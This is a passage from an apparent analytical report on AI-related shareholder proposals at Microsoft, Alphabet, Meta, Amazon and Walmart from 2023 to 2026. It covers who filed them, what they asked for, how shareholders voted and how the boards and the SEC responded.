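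The preliminary 2026 list from the AFL-CIO (2026), which runs to 8 May, includes no proposals labelled as AI. In one entry, the SOC Investment Group requested a report on how US immigration policy affects Alphabet. It argued that immigrants had been crucial to the company's AI work, almost the reverse of the argument in the H-1B proposal at Meta. At Amazon's 2026 meeting, the AFL-CIO Reserve Fund called for an independent board chair, which was not an AI proposal either.

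### Who filed the worker proposals of 2026?

United for Respect, a group that campaigns for retail workers, was behind the 2026 proposals on AI and workers at Amazon and Walmart. The Amazon proposal called for an independent council, made up mostly of warehouse and other frontline workers, to review the company's AI, robots and automated management (United for Respect, 2026). MarketBeat reported that Joan Morris, who works in an Amazon warehouse in Georgia, presented the proposal from the floor of the shareholder meeting.

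The group argued that automated systems for hiring, scheduling and discipline could amplify bias and drive away staff. It also claimed that Amazon had "announced plans to replace up to half a million jobs with robots". The source for this claim is a *New York Times* investigation of Amazon's plans, not a company announcement.

The Walmart proposal was more modest, requesting a report on the principles the company uses to address and measure the effects of AI and automation on its workforce. The Teamsters union had used very similar wording in a proposal at the restaurant chain Chipotle in 2024. Carrier Management (2026) names United for Respect as the filer of the Walmart proposal and quotes Ava Williams, an overnight worker at a Walmart in Spokane, who blamed AI-driven standards for "injuries, burnout, and high turnover".

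To support its case, the group's education fund surveyed Walmart workers between November 2025 and April 2026. Nearly 70% did not trust the company to put their well-being first as it introduced AI, and 58% reported less access to human managers or less contact with colleagues (United for Respect Education Fund, *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-103*, 2026). The fund was campaigning on the issue at the time, so the workers it reached may have been unusually critical. The fund's list of information that Walmart does not publish is more persuasive. It includes how injury rates and staff turnover differ between the company's highly automated sites and its older ones, which could show whether Williams's experience is common.

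### The National Legal and Policy Center and training data

NLPC has asked Microsoft (in 2024 and 2025), Meta (in 2025) and Alphabet (in 2026) for reports on AI data. It argues that AI developers need enormous amounts of good data and that the public internet may no longer supply enough. It fears that developers will turn to personal information, copyrighted works and the confidential material that business customers enter into AI products, harming internet users, authors and those customers.

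NLPC's request closely follows Arjuna's. Both groups ask for an annual report on risks to the company's "operations and finances, and to public welfare", the steps the company takes in response, and how it measures their effectiveness. NLPC replaces Arjuna's reference to misinformation with the "unethical or improper usage of external data", as the Microsoft text in PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability* shows. It also asks how the company will "mitigate those risks", where Arjuna's Alphabet text has "remediate those harms". NLPC's wording is easier for shareholders to accept, since it doesn't assume the company has already done damage. Arjuna's first proposal reached Microsoft's ballot a year before NLPC's, so NLPC probably adapted Arjuna's text.

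Little in NLPC's argument depends on conservative politics. In a speech to Microsoft's shareholders, NLPC associate director Luke Perlot cited the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit and Recall, a Windows feature that takes screenshots of what users do (NLPC, 2025). He added that politicians from both parties had pushed for AI laws. Many civil libertarians on the left share NLPC's fear that Microsoft's closeness to the government could help officials get around constitutional protections. The AFL-CIO also objects to AI training on copyrighted works without consent. At Alphabet in 2026, Zevin Asset Management, a socially responsible investor, filed a separate proposal on data privacy that cited the same lawsuit over Chrome's private browsing mode as NLPC's did.

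Investors who want more disclosure can also support NLPC's proposals without sharing its wider aims. Anima, an Italian asset manager, backed the 2024 Microsoft proposal because the requested report would help investors understand how the company manages the risks of using outside data. Kutxabank Gestión, a Spanish fund manager, declared support for at least one AI-related proposal from each of the four campaigns, according to PRI's database.

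Some of NLPC's evidence has little to do with training AI. At Meta, Perlot cited a €1.2 billion European fine for unlawful data transfers. More relevantly, he said in the speech published by NLPC (2025) that a change to Meta's privacy policy let it use people's personal images, videos and text to train models without their explicit consent. He argued that Meta could win customers by protecting privacy better than its rivals.

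NLPC's politics were clearer at Amazon in 2026, where it requested a report on the impact and cost of the company's climate commitments. Paul Chesser, who presented the proposal, pointed to Amazon's rising spending on AI and data centres and said that shareholders should know more about what its Climate Pledge costs. Trillium had raised the same conflict between AI's growth and climate goals at Alphabet, but it feared that the company would miss its targets, while NLPC worried about the cost of meeting them.

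### The five campaigns' demands

None of the five filers asks a company to adopt a particular AI policy. All of them argue that the harm they warn of could cost shareholders money, so the table lists only the other people they expect it to affect.

| Filer | Main AI-related requests | Harm | Who is harmed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEP | Report on censorship risks in Microsoft's European Security Program | Suppression of lawful speech | Europeans and possibly Americans | Disclosure |
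| Arjuna Capital | Annual reports on AI misinformation at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet | Falsehoods that mislead the public and sway elections | Voters and the wider public | Disclosure |
| Trillium | Algorithm transparency, board oversight of AI and a report on climate goals, all at Alphabet | Careless AI development; rising emissions | The public | Disclosure; a change to a board committee's charter |
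| AFL-CIO | Reports on AI use and ethical guidelines at five companies; a new committee at Amazon | Layoffs, biased decisions and unpaid use of creative work | Workers, writers and performers | Disclosure; a new board committee |
| NLPC | Annual reports on AI data at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet; cost of Amazon's climate pledges | Misuse of private or copyrighted data; surveillance | Internet users, authors and business customers | Disclosure |

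## How did shareholders vote, and how did companies respond?

On 5 December 2025, Microsoft's shareholders rejected all six shareholder proposals, but by very different margins. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2025) records 0.79% support for FEP's censorship audit and 0.69% for the American Conservative Values ETF's proposal on AI bias. The proposal on AI tools for oil and gas received 8.75%, and NLPC's proposal on AI data received 13.36%. The two human rights proposals received the most support, with 26.34% for the one on due diligence and 27.48% for the one on data centres.

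These percentages leave out abstentions. Holders of about 40 million shares voted for FEP's proposal, holders of roughly as many abstained, and holders of 5.1 billion voted against it. Holders of 684 million shares voted for NLPC's proposal. Even if everyone who voted for FEP's proposal also voted for NLPC's, as FEP had recommended, holders of at least 643 million shares supported the AI report requested by NLPC, a conservative group, but not the one requested by FEP.

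### The results by filer

The table gives support as a share of votes for and against. The last column estimates the independent vote at Alphabet and Meta, where founders hold most of the voting power.

| Filer | Subject | Company | Year | Support | Independent vote (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEP | Censorship risk | Microsoft | 2025 | 0.79% | – |
| American Conservative Values ETF | AI bias | Microsoft | 2025 | 0.69% | – |
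| Not confirmed | AI bias | Alphabet | 2025 | 0.46% | 1% |
| Arjuna Capital | AI misinformation | Microsoft | 2023 | 21.2% | – |
| Arjuna Capital | AI misinformation | Alphabet | 2024 | 17.6% | 37% |
| Arjuna Capital | AI misinformation | Microsoft | 2024 | 18.7% | – |
| AFL-CIO | AI use and ethics | Apple | 2024 | 37.5% | – |
| AFL-CIO | AI use and ethics | Netflix | 2024 | 43.3% | – |
| NLPC | AI data | Microsoft | 2024 | 36.2% | – |
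| NLPC | AI data | Microsoft | 2025 | 13.4% | – |
| NLPC | AI data | Meta | 2025 | 9.9% | 25% |
| NLPC | AI data | Alphabet | 2025 | 12.4% | 26% |
| NLPC | AI data | Meta | 2026 | 10.2% | 26% |
| NLPC | AI data | Alphabet | 2026 | 12.3% | 26% |
| Trillium (matched by subject) | Climate goals and AI's energy demand | Alphabet | 2026 | 7.4% | 16% |

The highest results all came in 2024. Average support for AI proposals at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The highest result at the three companies in 2026 was 18.4%, for a proposal at Amazon on whether data centres and AI would stop the company from meeting its emissions targets.

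Glass Lewis reports that the worker council proposal at Amazon received just 0.001% support in 2026, and takes this as a sign that investors dislike prescriptive proposals on AI governance. A worker presented the proposal from the floor. If it was not on the proxy card, shareholders who voted in advance could not support it, and the result is almost no evidence of their opinion. Excluding it would raise the 2026 average to 8.4% at most, so average support would still have fallen.

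SHARE's proposal for board oversight of AI at Alphabet, which was similar to Trillium's 2024 proposal, won 3.7% of the vote. Glass Lewis suggests that investors may have worried about overloading the audit committee. If so, they objected to giving that committee the work, not to overseeing AI.

### What the founders' votes hide

At the time of the 2026 meetings, founders held 60.8% of the voting power at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet. If every share at Meta voted and the founders opposed NLPC's proposal, its 10.2% support came from the other 39.2% of votes, which puts independent support at about 26% (0.102 / 0.392). Some outside shareholders don't vote, so the founders' share of the votes cast is larger than 60.8% and independent support is somewhat higher than 26%.

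The same correction, using the founders' 2026 voting power, raises support for the bias proposal at Alphabet only from 0.46% to just under 1% (0.0046 / 0.471). Founder control therefore cannot explain why the conservative speech proposals did so badly, and they got almost the same result at Microsoft, where no founder controls the vote.

Open MIC has published two estimates of independent shareholders' support for Arjuna's 2024 proposal at Meta, 53.6% and 56.3%, most likely because someone transposed two digits. Either figure would mean that most independent shareholders wanted the report, a better result than any other in this comparison.

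Shareholders at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet have voted twice on NLPC's data proposal, and the latest result at each company was below the 15% required to refile after a second vote. All three companies could leave it out of their proxy statements for up to three years, although about a quarter of independent shareholders at Meta and Alphabet supported it. FEP's audit proposal received less than the 5% required after a first vote.

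### Explaining the gaps

Two votes at Microsoft in December 2024 come close to a controlled comparison. Shareholders voted the same day on Arjuna's misinformation proposal and NLPC's data proposal, which used much the same template. NLPC's proposal received 36.19% of the vote and Arjuna's 18.67%, according to Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024). NLPC's conservative reputation evidently did not stop other investors from supporting a proposal whose subject appealed to them.

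National Legal and Policy Center's *Influential Proxy Advisor Backs NLPC's Proposal on Microsoft's AI Risks* reports that the proxy adviser Glass Lewis recommended a vote in favour, even though NLPC was by then known for anti-ESG proposals. The ADL, a Jewish civil rights group that opposed the 2025 human rights due diligence proposal as anti-Israel, complained that a major proxy adviser and Norway's state pension fund had both backed it.

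Support for NLPC's proposal at Microsoft fell by almost 23 percentage points the year after its success there. Alliance Advisors' *2025 U.S. Proxy Season Review* found that ISS backed only 12% of environmental and social proposals in 2025, against more than half in 2024. Average support for such proposals, excluding those from conservative investors, fell from 19.7% to 14.8%. But other repeat proposals at Microsoft lost much less support than NLPC's. The one on data centres fell from 32.03% to 27.48%, and the one on oil and gas from 9.71% to 8.75%. This general decline therefore probably explains only a few points of NLPC's loss.

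The rest may reflect the loss of a proxy adviser's support, or Microsoft's own efforts. Microsoft reported in its 2025 proxy statement that it had approached investors holding over 35% of its shares to discuss its AI data practices and the relevant laws. It could also cite a new EU requirement to publish summaries of training data, which gave shareholders a reason to think the report was no longer needed.

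None of this explains FEP's 0.79% support. Its request was conventional in form. The weak evidence linking the European Security Program to censorship may have lost it votes, but the bias proposal, which concerned Microsoft's own rules for AI output, did slightly worse. Institutions seem to reject this whole class of proposal, whatever the merits of each one.

Results at other companies support that reading. *Anti-ESG Proposals Surged in 2024 But Earned Less Support* (Welsh, 2024) counted 81 anti-ESG proposals that went to a vote in the first half of 2024, with average support of 1.9%. Gibson Dunn counted 54 in 2026, with average support of 1.0%, compared with 9.4% for social proposals from other filers. Morningstar's average for 2026 is higher, at 2.2%, perhaps because it classifies proposals by filer and so includes conservative groups' proposals on ordinary governance questions. FEP's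 result was normal for an anti-ESG proposal. NLPC's data proposal was the exception, most likely because investors could support it without taking a side in a political dispute.

### Does a vote against FEP mean a vote for the opposite policy?

Padfield has argued that a vote against a proposal does not show support for the policy it criticises. In January 2025, about 2% of Costco's shareholder votes backed a proposal from FEP's parent on the risks of the company's diversity policies, and news outlets ran headlines saying that 98% of shareholders supported diversity programmes. Padfield replied in *No, 98% of Costco's Shareholders Don't Support DEI* (RealClearMarkets, 2025) that the proposal had only asked for a report. He wrote that a shareholder could oppose it because reports waste money, because management advised a vote against, or because large asset managers wanted to stay out of partisan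 disputes. He estimated that the three largest asset managers and two largest proxy advisers together influenced more than half of the votes.

Michael Levin, who edits a publication for activist investors, reaches a similar conclusion but is less sympathetic to the filers. In *It's Not That Investors Oppose Anti-ESG Proposals…* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), he argues that institutions regard most advisory proposals as a nuisance, whichever side files them. Vanguard opposed every ESG and anti-ESG proposal it voted on in 2024. Levin criticises the campaign group ShareAction for treating 3% support for an anti-diversity proposal at Apple as proof that investors valued Apple's diversity programmes.

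At Microsoft, about 1.34 billion shares supported the proposal for a report on human rights due diligence, and 40 million supported FEP's. At least 1.3 billion shares, around a quarter of the votes on FEP's proposal, therefore belonged to holders who were willing to request a report from Microsoft that day but did not support this one. Padfield's explanation for FEP's defeat, a general dislike of reports, does not fit these holders, though it could be right about many of the other three-quarters.

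His logical point still holds. A shareholder who wanted the human rights report might have rejected FEP's because the evidence was thin, without wanting Microsoft to help anyone censor speech. Similarly, the 81% vote against Arjuna's proposal in 2024 does not show that shareholders supported misinformation.

Padfield goes further and argues that votes from conflicted asset managers deserve less weight. This argument is about who should decide, and is not evidence of what those managers thought of the proposal. In *After Years of Weaponizing Shareholder Voting, Will the Big Three Escape Accountability?*, Padfield has since suggested treating the sale of "passive" funds as false advertising if the manager votes their shares actively without prominent disclosure.

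### The boards' replies

Microsoft's board told shareholders that FEP had mischaracterised the European Security Program and that the threats to free expression were "hypothetical". It described the programme as limited in scope and aimed at cybercriminals and hostile states. It also argued that a new report would duplicate existing assessments by the Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics. In these assessments, independent assessors examine how each member company protects free expression and privacy. Microsoft had completed four and was undergoing a fifth.

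The board called this "an external audit of the sort called for in this proposal", though FEP had not asked for an outside audit. More importantly, the board never said the assessors would examine the European Security Program, which was only a few months old. It did say, in its reply to the bias proposal, that the fifth round covered consumer AI. The GNI assessment is therefore a better answer to the American Conservative Values ETF than to FEP.

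The board's answer on bias had a different weakness. It listed a report on Microsoft's safeguards against misinformation and disinformation among those that it said already addressed the filer's concerns, but the filer regarded such safeguards as the source of the bias. The board also did not discuss the content rule that the filer had quoted.

NLPC got a more specific reply. Microsoft said it does not train its models on material behind paywalls or on sites that opt out, removes identifying information from Copilot chats before training on them, and lets consumers exclude their chats altogether. It does not train on commercial customers' chats, which addresses one of NLPC's main fears. But the board did not provide the measure NLPC had requested of how well these policies work, and it referred questions about OpenAI's data to OpenAI.

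Microsoft's board acknowledged that the company had "significantly enhanced" its explanations of its policies each year the proposal on data centres returned. Shareholders had never passed the proposal, but support of around 30% was apparently enough to make the company explain more.

Arjuna has a weaker claim to credit for Microsoft's first Responsible AI Transparency Report. Microsoft published it in May 2024, five months after Arjuna's proposal won 21.2% of the vote, but had already promised an annual report in July 2023 as part of voluntary commitments to the White House. The vote may have influenced the report's contents, but it did not prompt the decision to publish. The report evidently did not satisfy Arjuna and its partners, who filed again in July 2024.

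### Exclusions and private deals

Apple and Disney asked SEC staff to let them leave the AFL-CIO's AI proposals off their 2024 ballots, and the staff refused both requests. The proposal at Apple then received 37.5% of the vote. The AFL-CIO withdrew its proposals at Disney and Comcast before a vote. If those two companies made commitments in return, the federation may have gained more from them than from the 43.3% vote for its proposal at Netflix.

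The SEC staff's refusals to let companies exclude proposals had made a difference at Amazon. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals on various subjects. Staff agreed in five cases, filers withdrew three proposals, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026, when staff no longer judged such disputes, Amazon gave notice that it would exclude seven proposals, and none reached a vote, according to Glass Lewis. Alphabet filed one exclusion notice and Meta none. Across all US companies, the share of proposals excluded rose only from 25% to 26% by Gibson Dunn's count, although more filers went to court. In a few cases, companies included a proposal in their proxy statements after the filer sued or negotiated.

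Conservative groups have also won concessions without winning votes. Three weeks before its 2025 meeting, Microsoft signed an agreement with Alliance Defending Freedom, which had accused it of denying software discounts to religious groups over their beliefs. Investors represented by the Alliance had planned to raise the accusations at the meeting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Facing Conservative Pressure, Disavows Religion Bias* (2025). Although the agreement did not concern AI, it suggests that a company may settle a complaint even when it expects to win the vote easily.

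### The fight to keep shareholder proposals

NLPC used the same approach to defend the proposal process. Before the SEC published its plan to rescind Rule 14a-8, NLPC asked Microsoft to preserve shareholders' right to put proposals on the ballot. It filed similar requests at Procter & Gamble and Oracle, according to *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026). *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026) reports that Microsoft settled, agreeing to preserve those rights through 2027 even if the federal rule is eliminated.

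NLPC, a conservative filer, is campaigning on the same side as shareholder advocates such as McRitchie, who opposes the SEC's plan. ESG filers have at least as much to lose, because their proposals generally win more votes and the prospect of a vote gives them leverage in negotiations. Microsoft's promise may be less useful to FEP. If the company keeps the current refiling thresholds along with the right to file, it can still exclude another proposal for a censorship audit because the last one won only 0.79% of the vote.
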